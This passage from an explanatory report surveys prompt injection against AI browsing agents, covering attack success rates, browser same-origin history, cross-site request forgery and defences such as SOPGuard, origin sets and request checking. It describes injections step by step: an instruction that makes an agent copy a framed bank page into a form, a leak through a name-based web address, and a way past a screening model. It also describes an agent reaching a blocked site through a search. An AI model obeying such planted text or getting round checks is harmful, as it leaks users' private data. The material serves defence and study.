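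Results look better in other settings. In screen-based computer use, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts. A web browsing test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios. Of those 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with the filter and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. However, Anthropic had developed the browsing attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and nobody had reworked them to get past the new safeguards.

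### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 500 attempts, that chance rises to 99%. Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the two chances of success to about 10% and 39%, but an attacker who can make ten times as many attempts has about the same chance as before.

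Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 98% after only 20. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Similarly, at 9.26% per attempt, Shade should have broken all 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts, but it failed on nine.

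An average success rate hides differences between scenarios. If half of all scenarios are impossible to attack and 2% of attempts succeed in the other half, the average is still 1%. But the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 43%, compared with 63% if every scenario had a 1% rate, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. The average may therefore overstate or understate the risk to a company with one particular agent.

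An attacker's learning has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, but the attacker in the Data Sentinel test failed almost completely at the start, had a few partial successes by chance and then improved quickly. David C recommends that defenders log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to perfect an attack and the failures may reveal it. Logging them helps only if the attacker practises on the defender's system.

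An attacker can also try many victims once each instead of one victim many times. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads it has a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker will average ten successes, whether or not the agents' failures are independent. But agents built on the same model tend to obey the same text, so the actual number could easily be zero or several hundred.

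### Whether training can close the gap

David C's argument shows that a language model has no guaranteed boundary between instructions and data, but not how often a well-trained model will confuse them. Human assistants have no parser to separate the two either, yet most can read a letter asking for money without sending any. A model might likewise learn the difference so well that the lack of a guarantee hardly matters in practice.

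Decent evidence supports this reply. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for new injections. In OpenAI's own tests of injections hidden in outside content, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, about an eighteenfold reduction. Anthropic said that Opus 5 had improved on its predecessor more in injection robustness than in any other area of agent safety, and The Decoder reported that no attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Nasr and colleagues offer a reason to expect such gains. In earlier work on image recognition, the robustness gained from training on a fixed set of attacks did not last, but training against attacks that the developer kept optimising during the process produced real robustness.

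That robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training, though, and the same limit seems to apply here. OpenAI's internal test also uses GPT-Red, so it is close to what the model trained on. Against Gray Swan's external attacks, Astra still failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder gave Opus 5 a failure rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark in the summer, and the rate was 4.8% on the enlarged version in September. The most serious evidence against the reply is the 91% that the stronger Shade attacker achieved against Opus 5. An injection rate depends partly on the attacker, which a company deploying an agent can't choose.

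Trained resistance does raise the attacker's costs. If attempts were independent, cutting the success rate from 0.6% to 0.1% would raise the average number of attempts per success from 167 to 1,000. Those 1,000 attempts would cost 20 cents at the price Barth and colleagues once paid to attract visitors to a web page, a fiftieth of a cent each. The attacker probably spends more on the skilled work of finding a text that succeeds at all, but can then use that text against every user of the same model until the developer retrains the model. Trained resistance may be enough protection for an agent that recommends speakers, but it is much less reassuring for one that can pay a company's invoices.

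So David C's practical conclusion still holds despite the improved numbers, even if "never" turns out to be too pessimistic. Websites suffered a decade of SQL injection before safer defaults made it rare, and David C fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build models into everything before they consider injection. David C advises putting ordinary software around the model to restrict what it can do, and likes a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a stranger, its privileges should drop to that stranger's. Zverev and colleagues go further when they test such restrictions, assuming that once untrusted text has reached a model, the attacker dictates everything the model writes. They count a defence as successful only if the user is still safe.

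## The same-origin policy

David C liked the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the stranger whose text it is reading. Browsers have applied a similar rule to scripts, called the same-origin policy, since the mid-1990s. It lets a script read data belonging to the page it runs in but, with a few exceptions, not anyone else's data.

The policy matters mostly because of cookies. A *cookie* is a short piece of text that a site stores in the browser. The browser sends it back with later requests to that site, which is how a bank recognises a customer who has already logged in. Suppose the customer opens a football page in another tab. A script on that page can make the browser request the customer's bank statement, and under the web's original rules the browser attaches the bank's cookie to the request. The bank then sends the statement, but the same-origin policy stops the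 script from reading it.

### How Netscape arrived at the rule

In *The Same-Origin Saga*, Eich (2012) recalled creating the policy "under duress" for versions 2, 3 and 4 of Netscape's browser. Bad press was probably part of the duress. According to *Security Holes and Security Hobbles*, in *JavaScript: The Definitive Guide*, Netscape at first plugged security holes one at a time as it found them. In Navigator 2.0, a script could open an invisible frame showing the browser's own list of stored files, read the links in it and send the user's browsing history to a server. The same trick with a `file:///` address revealed the names of the folders on the user's disk. Another script submitted an invisible form by email, which gave the page's author every visitor's email address.

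Netscape fixed many of these holes in version 2.0.1 and let users turn JavaScript off, but people found new holes almost immediately. Version 2.0.2 stopped scripts from reading anything in a window whose contents came from a different web server. This general restriction blocked the history trick, the disk trick, and any similar tricks that nobody had found yet. It also prevented scripts from the internet from reading pages behind a company's firewall. Internet Explorer 3.0 lacked the restriction, so a script there could list the programs in a user's start menu.

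The restriction also broke harmless scripts. For example, a developer could not publish a debugging tool on one site for use on pages from another. Netscape therefore tried a different approach, *data tainting*, in Navigator 3.0. *The Data-Tainting Security Model*, from the same book, describes this approach. Scripts could read private data, but could send it to a server that didn't own it only if the user agreed. Each private value carried a label naming its owner, and anything computed from it inherited the label.

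Keeping track of the labels was difficult. Suppose `b` is a private yes-or-no value and a script runs this line:

`if (b == true) newb = true; else newb = false;`

Now `newb` equals `b`, although the script never copied it. To prevent this, Navigator labelled the whole script once the script had tested a private value in a condition. Netscape left tainting off by default, partly because users who turned it on had to answer many dialog boxes. The book predicted that tainting would become standard in the next version, but JavaScript 1.2 dropped it, according to Oracle's *JavaScript Security*, a guide that Netscape wrote in 1999.

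Security researchers call this general approach *information-flow control*. It is more permissive than the same-origin policy, but the browser must track each piece of data for as long as a script can use it. The same-origin policy needs only one check, when the script tries to read data.

### Origins and the label check

An *origin* is the scheme, host and port of a web address. The scheme is the part before the colon, usually `https` for encrypted connections or `http` for unencrypted ones. The host is the server's name, and the port is a number that distinguishes services on the same machine. If the address doesn't include a port, the browser assumes 443 for `https` and 80 for `http`. Two addresses have the same origin only if all three parts match.

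The table compares some addresses with `https://shop.example.com/orders`, whose origin is (https, shop.example.com, 443).

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://shop.example.com/reviews/lamp` | Yes | Only the path differs |
| `https://shop.example.com:443/orders` | Yes | 443 is the default port |
| `http://shop.example.com/orders` | No | Different scheme and port |
| `https://shop.example.com:8443/orders` | No | Different port |
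| `https://example.com/orders` | No | Different host |
| `https://shop.example.org/orders` | No | Different host |

The details of the same-origin policy took time to settle. In Netscape's 1999 guide, an address that included the default port had a different origin from the same address without it.

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines origins, explains why the host alone is not enough to identify an origin. An attacker who controls a network can alter an unencrypted page on its way to the user. If `http://example.com` and `https://example.com` were one origin, a script planted in the first could read the second, and encrypting the second would do little to protect it. The full host name matters because different people may run different parts of a domain. A university's grading system at `grades.example.edu` should not share an origin with pages that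 students publish at `example.edu`.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set out the check as a comparison of labels. In the football example, it goes like this:

1. The browser loads the football page, creates an environment for its scripts and labels that environment (https, football.example, 443).
2. The browser labels the bank's data (https, bank.example, 443).
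3. The football page's script asks to read the bank's data.
4. The browser compares the two labels, finds that the hosts differ and refuses.

A script gets its label from the page that includes it, even if another company's server supplied the script. When a bank adds an advertising network's script to its page, that script can read whatever the page can. Eich proposed in 2012 that browsers give such scripts a distinguishable label, but the scripts still run with the page's full authority.

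### Embedding and sending

Browsers are much less strict about two other things that pages do across origins, the first of which is *embedding*. A page may display images, apply stylesheets, run scripts and show whole pages in frames from any origin, but it generally can't read their contents. Barth notes that a page can still learn the height and width of another origin's image, so a site that shows members a larger picture than it shows strangers may reveal who is a member. Embedded scripts leak more, and W3C's *Same Origin Policy* warns sites not to rely on the policy to protect data in a format that also works as JavaScript, because any page can run it as a script.

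The second is *sending*. Clicking a link or submitting a form sends a request to another origin, and the request can carry data. W3C points out that if browsers blocked this, "each origin would be allowed to link only to itself". A page may freely send GET and POST requests, the kinds that links and forms have always produced, but browsers require the other server's permission for kinds such as DELETE.

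The web developed around these habits before anyone wrote the policy down, and W3C says that no single same-origin policy exists. *Same Origin Policy Security Evaluation* (2017) lists separate sets of rules for network requests, windows, cookies and pages that the browser generates itself. Plug-ins such as Java and Flash had their own versions.

### Cross-origin resource sharing and postMessage

Sites often have good reasons to share data. The earliest exception to the policy let a page at `store.company.com` declare its domain to be `company.com`. Another of the company's pages that did the same could then read and change everything in the first page. Ruderman, in *The Same Origin Policy*, notes that a page could shorten its domain but not claim an unrelated one, such as `othercompany.com`. Two newer mechanisms let a site share much less than this.

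*Cross-origin resource sharing* (CORS) lets a server choose which other origins may read its replies. Suppose a travel site, `https://trips.example`, wants to show forecasts from `https://weather.example`:

1. The travel page's script requests a forecast. The browser adds a line to the request, the `Origin` header, naming `https://trips.example`.
2. The weather server sends the forecast with a header of its own, `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://trips.example`.
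3. The browser checks that the two origins match and gives the forecast to the script.

If the second header is missing, the browser withholds the forecast from the script, even though the forecast has already reached the user's computer. Before sending a request that a link or form could not have made, the browser sends a *preflight*, a separate request to check whether the server will accept the real one. This protects older servers whose developers never expected other sites to send such requests.

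A server with public data can put an asterisk in the header, which lets every origin read the reply. Browsers won't accept the asterisk for requests that carry the user's cookies, because those replies may be private. Some developers get around this by having the server approve whatever origin the request names. If the server also permits cookies, any site a user visits can then read that user's private data from the server.

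*postMessage* passes messages between open pages, such as a shop's page and a payment company's form in a frame inside it. The sending page specifies which origin may receive the message, and the browser attaches the sender's origin. The receiving page's developer has to check that origin. If the payment company's developer forgets, a hostile page can load the form and send it commands as though it were the shop.

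### Cross-site request forgery

The freedom to send requests allows a serious attack. Suppose a bank takes instructions for transfers through a form on its website, and a logged-in customer visits a hostile page containing a copy of that form:

`<form action="https://bank.example/transfer" method="POST">`

The attacker has filled in the amount and their own account number, and a script submits the form as soon as the page opens. Under the original cookie rules, the browser attaches the customer's cookie, so the bank sees an ordinary request from a customer and pays. The same-origin policy prevents the hostile page from reading the bank's reply, but the attacker doesn't need the reply to receive the money.

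This is *cross-site request forgery* (CSRF). Zeller and Edward Felten found four such flaws on four sites, which Zeller announced in *Popular Websites Vulnerable to Cross-Site Request Forgery Attacks* (2008). They believed one was the first known CSRF flaw to allow transfers out of a financial institution. All four sites fixed the problems. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, by Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, described a variation in which the hostile page logs the victim into an honest site under the attacker's account. If the victim doesn't notice and enters a card number, the attacker may be able to use it.

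CSRF is a *confused deputy* problem. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing records. One customer, who had no permission to write to the billing file, named it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to write there and overwrote the records.

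The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became dangerous when Tymshare gave it the extra permission. Hardy considers having the compiler check for the billing file's name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concludes that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which it was using for a particular task.

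Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

In CSRF, the browser is the deputy. It combines a request from the attacker's page with the authority of the user's cookie, and the bank can't tell that the two came from different parties. A common repair works rather like a capability. The bank puts a secret random value, an anti-forgery token, in its own transfer form and rejects any request that lacks it. The same-origin policy stops the hostile page from reading the bank's form and obtaining the token. But the bank's developers have to protect every form that matters, because an attacker can exploit any one they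 miss.

### SameSite cookies

Browser makers later changed how cookies work so that less depended on each site's developers. A site can give a cookie a `SameSite` setting. With `Strict`, the browser sends the cookie only with requests that start from the same site. `Lax` also allows it when the user follows an ordinary link from elsewhere, so someone who clicks a link to a shop is still logged in. `None` keeps the old behaviour. In 2020, 25 years after Netscape released JavaScript, Chrome began treating cookies without a setting as `Lax`, so the forged transfer reaches the bank without the customer's cookie and the bank asks for a login.

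`Lax` still allows some forged requests. If a bank lets an ordinary link trigger a transfer, a hostile page can send the browser to that link, and the browser will include the cookie. `Lax` also works by *site*, which is coarser than an origin because it includes only the scheme and the registered domain name. `https://forum.example.com` and `https://pay.example.com` have different origins but belong to the same site, so a hostile script on the forum can still forge requests to the payment pages.

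### What the rule takes for granted

The same-origin check doesn't depend on what a script does or who wrote it. A malicious script and a weather widget have the same access if they run on the same page, so the rehearsed evasions that defeated the XSS Auditor don't work against it. In Chrome's original design, Barth and colleagues left the check to the renderer, the low-privilege process that handles pages. An attacker who took over a renderer could therefore read every site's cookies until Chrome began separating sites by process.

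The policy also treats everything within an origin as equally trustworthy. If a university publishes all its students' pages at `https://example.edu`, a script on one student's page can read any other page there that the visitor can access. Barth calls the choice of unit partly "a historical artifact" and warns against trying to restrict one page within an origin, because that page can usually gain the restricted access through another. This is also why cross-site scripting is so damaging.

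Sites that accept uploads can reduce the risk by serving them as images, which have no authority to read anything. This can fail because some browsers infer a file's type from its contents to handle badly configured servers. A browser that treats an uploaded "image" as a web page will run any scripts in it with the site's authority.

Every piece of data needs a known owner. Web pages nearly always have one because they arrive from an address, but a file on the user's disk does not come from any website. Browsers once gave such files very broad access, and Barth says the most secure option is to treat each file as a separate origin. Ownership is even harder to assign when an AI agent writes a paragraph that draws on pages from three sites.

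## Origin boundaries for AI agents that browse

An *agentic browser* has a built-in agent that reads pages and acts on them for the user. The same-origin policy still stops a script on a football page from reading a bank statement in another tab. But the policy doesn't restrict the agent, which reads pages with the user's logins and can type what it read on one site into a form on another. An attacker whose text can steer the agent can therefore reach the bank statement without a script.

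Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe how this could happen when a user asks for nothing more than a summary:

1. The attacker's page embeds a page from another site, such as the user's bank, in a frame. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's script from reading the frame.
2. The attacker's page also contains a planted instruction. It tells the agent that any summary must include the frame's contents, and that the summary belongs in a form on the page.
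3. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
4. The agent reads both the page and the frame, and types its summary into the form.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the bank details.

An outer page that tries to steal from a site it frames will seldom get a secret, because a bank can refuse to appear in other sites' frames and cookie rules often leave a framed page logged out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner worry more about the reverse, in which an advertisement in a frame steals from the page around it. A webmail page that shows advertisements is a natural target, since the outer page contains the private data and the site itself included the frame.

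### Tests of seven agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026, using pages they built on two domains. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode, which lets it act on pages. The table shows what the agents did.

| Product | Read frames from other origins | Read tabs from other origins | Typed into a page when asked |
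|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Asked to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

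A "no" can mean that the software gave the agent no way to do something, or only that the model declined. In Firefox, it clearly means the former. When the user clicks a button to summarise a page, Firefox sends the model the outer page's text without indicating that frames exist, so no wording on the page can expose a frame's contents to the model. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in its summaries at first but later stopped, which suggests that its "no" may depend on the model.

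The attack requires an agent that can both read other sites' frames and type into pages, and the same four agents did both. It also requires a planted instruction that the agent will follow. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried only a simple one. Atlas in Agent Mode followed it, and they completed the theft in both directions, from the frame to the outer page and from the outer page to the frame. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the other preconditions but refused the instruction. Those three relied only on the model's probabilistic resistance to prompt injection, rather than a fixed rule like the same-origin policy, to protect one site's data from an attacker on another.

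An agent that can type and click can also forge actions on another site, as in cross-site request forgery. Claude for Chrome carries an extra risk because it is a browser extension with permission to work on every site. At the researchers' request, it ran JavaScript inside a frame from another origin. Both Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode also read passwords that the page displayed only as dots. The researchers typed these requests themselves, so the tests show what a successful injection could do, but not that one would succeed.

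The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In their public FAQ, updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome, and rate Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

### Four trust zones

Frames are only one of the routes by which data can cross between sites. An audit of several unnamed products, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), maps the others by dividing an agentic browser's surroundings into four *trust zones*:

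- the *chat context*, which holds the conversation and everything the agent has read so far;
- *third-party servers*, usually those of the company that runs the model;
- the *browsing origins*, meaning each site the user visits, with its own private data;
- the *external network*, which includes the attacker's pages and files.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, names four kinds of unwanted movement between these zones. Untrusted text can enter the chat from outside. Private data can enter the chat from a site where the user has an account. Data in the chat can change something on such a site, for example by logging the user in. Data in the chat can also leave in a request to an outside server. Each of an agent's tools opens at least one of these routes, and the serious attacks combine several.

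In one demonstration, the attacker's text, in a file on a code-sharing site, told the agent that "summarise" meant carrying out the instructions in the file. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened a second site, where the user was logged in. The browser attached the user's cookies as usual, and the agent found the user's name on the page. It then opened an address made from that name, such as `https://John.wikipedia.org`. The browser has to look up the address to determine that no such page exists, so anyone who can watch unencrypted lookups sees the name. The firm used this trick to get past lists of approved domains. It also leaked data through Google searches by adding rare words that an attacker could monitor.

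Another attack logged the user into the attacker's account. It resembles the forged login that Barth, Jackson and Mitchell described for ordinary browsers, except that the attacker only had to use a web page to persuade the agent to open a login link.

Content can also remain in the chat context after the page it came from is closed. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet listed seven that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had planted on different test pages during their experiments. They point out that content from a fake page could enter this memory without any injection. For example, a user might have the agent summarise a fake bank page. If the user asks for the bank's phone number weeks later, the agent may give the one from the fake page, even if it recognised the fraud when summarising it, because its memory does not record where the number came from.

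### How often agents leak data between sites

Demonstrations like these show that a leak is possible but not how likely it is. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SOPBench to measure this. In each run, the user asks the agent to do something with private data on one site, then moves to a second site and asks for something harmless, such as a reply to a post. The attacker has planted a request on the second site for the private data, which is still in the agent's history.

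The private data comes from ten categories of site, including banks, pharmacies, airlines and email. The five destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are imitations, so that no real person's data is at risk. Wang and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so partial leaks don't raise the rates.

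They ran three open-source agents 100 times on each of the 50 source-destination pairs. With hand-written attacks, the violation rate ranged from 3% to 100%, depending on the agent, the model and the pair. When a second model repeatedly rewrote the attack after failures, the lowest rate rose to 31%. The destination mattered a great deal. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS, the most recent of the three agents, leaked HR data to Reddit in 3% of runs and to a Google Form in 81%. Every other kind of data reached the form in all 100 runs. An attacker can own a whole form, and a form normally asks for information, so the planted request may have seemed part of the task.

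Wang and colleagues had to operate the two commercial products, Comet and Atlas, by hand, and managed only three runs per pair. Two leaks in three runs are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 99%, so the result for any one pair means very little. The combined results are more informative. Atlas leaked in 99 of its 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked at least once on most pairs, although it had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple instruction a few months earlier. That refusal was evidently due more to the instruction than to Comet.

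All these models predate GPT-6 Astra, which resists injection much better than its predecessors, so current rates are probably lower. But detecting the planted text was difficult. Of five detectors, WebSentinel missed at most 1% of contaminated pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, and BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of contaminated pages.

In a SOPBench test with no attacker, Wang and colleagues put a page with private data in a frame on another site's page. They had the user ask BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. BrowserOS copied the private data into the outer page every time, with all three models and in all nine pairs tested.

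The 100% rate shows that BrowserOS had no boundary at the edge of a frame, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary browsing exposes anyone's data. The user asked for a summary of everything visible, so the agent arguably obeyed. The test also assumes a private page that allows other sites to frame it. When the user visited the two sites one after the other, with nothing planted on the second, the researchers saw no leaks.

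### When carrying data is the task

A script seldom needs another site's data, and when it does, cross-origin resource sharing lets the other site's server grant permission. But people often use an agent to carry data between sites. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) gives Google's example of a family trip, for which the agent opens several airline and hotel websites and compares their prices. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) describes an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another.

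Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule in which the browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent can make any request. Once the list contains one origin, the agent can make requests only to that origin. With two or more, it can make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced what the model wrote. Each attached file counts as a separate origin, and a web search counts as many origins.

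The rule would stop the cross-site thefts above, and it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. But read literally, it would prevent an agent working on the family trip from opening a second airline's site, and an agent that starts with a web search from opening any of the results. Trail of Bits also suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies. That protects the user's accounts, but the user must log in again wherever the task requires it.

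A less strict rule could permit some transfers between origins, but the origins' names don't contain enough information to decide which ones. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form, and a hostile review on the shop's site contains an instruction to steal the address by posting it in a public reply. Both transfers send data from the mail site to the shop, so a check that compares only the two origins has to allow both or block both. They differ in whether the user wanted them, and the user expressed that in a sentence of English. Researchers and browser makers have tried several ways to solve this problem.

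### Labelling what the agent has read

Wang and colleagues' own repair, SOPGuard, is a relative of the data tainting that Netscape tried in 1996. It keeps a database of what the agent has read, in which each item carries the origin it came from. When the agent makes something new out of those items, the result inherits all of their labels:

labels(result) = labels(item 1) ∪ labels(item 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means the sets are combined. If the agent reads a fare on `https://air.example` and a room price on `https://hotel.example` and adds them, the total carries both labels. Before the agent enters text in a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If the agent tries to type the total into a box on the hotel's site, the airline's label doesn't match, so SOPGuard pauses and asks the user to approve or deny the transfer.

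Ordinary software can't see inside a language model to tell which items the agent used. The safe assumption is that everything in the history contributed to everything the agent writes, but then nearly every action after the first site would raise an alarm. SOPGuard instead asks the model to name the items it used. Human annotators checked the answers for tasks involving two to ten origins. They scored each answer by dividing the number of labels on both the model's list and the correct list by the number on at least one of them. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 out of 1, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did somewhat worse.

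Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the violation rate to zero in every SOPBench setting, including the frame test. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, but they took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the extra model calls cost money. Approved transfers don't count as violations, so the zero rate shows only that SOPGuard requested approval whenever it should have. Users may still approve transfers they should refuse, since people tend to approve such requests out of habit.

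The labels depend on a model that has just read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested attacks that tried to make the model treat the stolen data as coming from the attacker's own page. Hand-written attacks had almost no effect, and optimised ones raised the violation rate slightly after many more attempts than usual. The researchers accept that stronger attacks may exist. Using labels is still much better than relying on the model to refuse the theft, because the attacker has to deceive it about two things at once, but it gives a weaker guarantee than comparing two web addresses.

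SOPGuard's check, as Wang and colleagues describe it, applies when the agent uses a tool that enters text in a page. Trail of Bits leaked data in the addresses that the agent opened, so navigation would need the same check. Clicks can also disclose information. An agent that reads a bank statement and then ticks "income over $100,000" on another site has disclosed a fact without entering any text. Netscape had the same problem when a script tested a private value and set another one to match.

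The pop-up names the two origins involved. In the delivery address example, the order form and the hostile review would both produce a warning about data going from the mail site to the shop. A user who had just asked for that transfer would have little reason to refuse.

### Limiting the sites an agent can use

Chrome's design, called Agent Origin Sets, limits which sites the agent can interact with during a task, rather than following individual pieces of data. Parker describes two sets of origins. The agent may read from *read-only* origins, and it may also click and type on *read-writable* ones. If a frame's origin is in neither set, Chrome doesn't send the frame's contents to the model. For the recipe task, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set.

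When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a *gating function* decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The function is a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model that reviews the agent's proposed actions. It never sees web content, so text on a page can't reach it directly, though it still relies partly on a model's judgement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google hasn't explained how the function determines relevance or how well it handles malicious input. A fixed rule restricts web addresses that the model composes itself to known, public ones, which should block tricks like `John.wikipedia.org`.

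Parker announced the design on 8 December 2025 and wrote that Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Google launched the agent as auto browse on 28 January 2026. Google Cloud describes it as limited to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". Around the time of the launch, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins. This fits a version that did not track the read-only set, although Chrome might instead have treated the frames as part of a page the user had chosen to share.

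Origin sets protect best against attacks that target sites unrelated to the task. An injected instruction on a recipe page can't send the agent to the user's bank unless the gating function wrongly allows it. The sets add little inconvenience for the user, because most tasks involve few sites and Chrome determines the sets itself. They protect much less within a task, since data can pass from any readable origin to any writable one. If the user's mail site and a shop both belong to the task, an instruction in a hostile review could still lead the agent to disclose the delivery address.

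### Third parties inside a page

Frames have clear boundaries, but much third-party content isn't in a frame. For example, an advertising company's script runs with the origin of the page that includes it, so the browser treats any paragraph the script adds as the site's own.

Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, measured how often browsers fail to identify third-party content on 1,270 home pages. Iqbal modified the pages' JavaScript environment to record which script had created or changed each element, such as a paragraph, a button or a text field. By origin alone, the browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements and 90.3% of those that accept text. Chrome's hiding of frames also misses third-party content in the main page, because an advertiser's text there carries an approved origin. Any other defence that takes its labels from the browser, including SOPGuard's, has the same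 limitation.

Iqbal's system, INTACT, labels each element with the party that wrote it and shows the model only one element at a time, so a planted note can influence the decision about that note but not the decision about the "Buy" button next to it. The surrounding software then rejects any step that the element doesn't support, such as a click on plain text, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

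To test the design, Iqbal told the model to obey every planted instruction. An ordinary agent that read the whole page at once followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through, but they only led to a question to the user. On the same 1,091 pages without attacks, INTACT would not have needed to ask the user anything on 979 of the tasks.

With this isolation, an average task took 55 calls to the model instead of one, and planning took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, though running calls in parallel could recover much of the time. Iqbal reports that the isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The isolation also prevents comparing values in different elements, so an agent built this way couldn't pick the cheapest of several flights on a page. Iqbal tested single pages and excluded attacks that span several, so another defence would have to address data carried between sites.

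### Tools that pages offer to agents

Websites may soon interact with agents more directly. WebMCP, a draft standard at the W3C, lets a page register tools that an agent can call. A shop could offer a "checkout" tool, for example, so that the agent doesn't have to find the right button. Chrome's guidance warns that such tools can manipulate agents, as Montti reported in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (2026).

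The draft relies on the same-origin policy to separate one party's tools from another's. But an advertiser's script on a shop's page shares the shop's origin, so it can remove the shop's "checkout" tool and register its own under the same name. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool an owner to prevent this. A script that registers a tool receives an unforgeable token, and only a script that holds this token can change or remove the tool. The token is a capability of the kind Hardy proposed for Tymshare's compiler. In tests, attempts to overwrite or remove other scripts' tools succeeded 20 times out of 20 without this protection and always failed with it.

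Proving who owns a tool doesn't prove that the owner is honest. The advertiser's script can register its own new tool, get a valid token for it, and plant an instruction in the tool's description. The system then labels the tool as trusted. With these labels as the only defence, 71 of 80 planted descriptions worked, compared with 69 of 80 with no defence. The browser can't distinguish the shop's script from the advertiser's because both have the same origin. Lee and colleagues conclude that the standard itself would have to let a site declare which scripts it trusts.

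Lee and colleagues added a second model to read tool descriptions before the main agent did, and it stopped all 80 attacks. An attacker who knew that model's instructions then got past it with 15 of 16 payloads, mostly after one rewrite, by moving the bait from the description to the tool's name. Their system also runs as JavaScript inside the page, so a browser maker would have to build it into the browser for the tokens to be as secure as the design assumes.

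In another of their experiments, a tool on one page returned text telling the agent to make a bank transfer, and the user then moved to another page. The attack worked in 80% of runs. Removing the tool when the user left its page only reduced this to 70%, because the text was still in the conversation. The rate fell to zero when the system also treated everything the removed tool had returned as untrusted. A traditional browser provides much of this protection automatically, since a page's scripts stop running when the user leaves it.

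### Checking the requests that leave the browser

The remaining approach checks what the agent is about to do, regardless of what it has read. This is hard because an agentic browser acts through clicks and keystrokes. A rule against clicking a particular point on the screen is useless because that point might be "Delete" on one page and "Next" on another. Rules about navigation are also easy to get around. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from opening Hacker News directly, but it got there by searching for the site and clicking the result.

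Their system, ceLLMate, checks network requests instead. Whatever sequence of clicks leads to a purchase, the browser eventually has to send the shop's server a request to place the order. ceLLMate intercepts each request and looks it up in an *agent sitemap*, a list from the site's developers of what its requests mean. In simplified form, the check works like this:

1. The user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for under $50.
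2. A model that sees only this request, and no web pages, selects the permissions for the task from a prepared list. One of them allows an order if the total is at most $50.
3. The user confirms the permissions.
4. When the browser tries to send an order for $80, ceLLMate blocks it. It also blocks requests to sites that the task doesn't involve.

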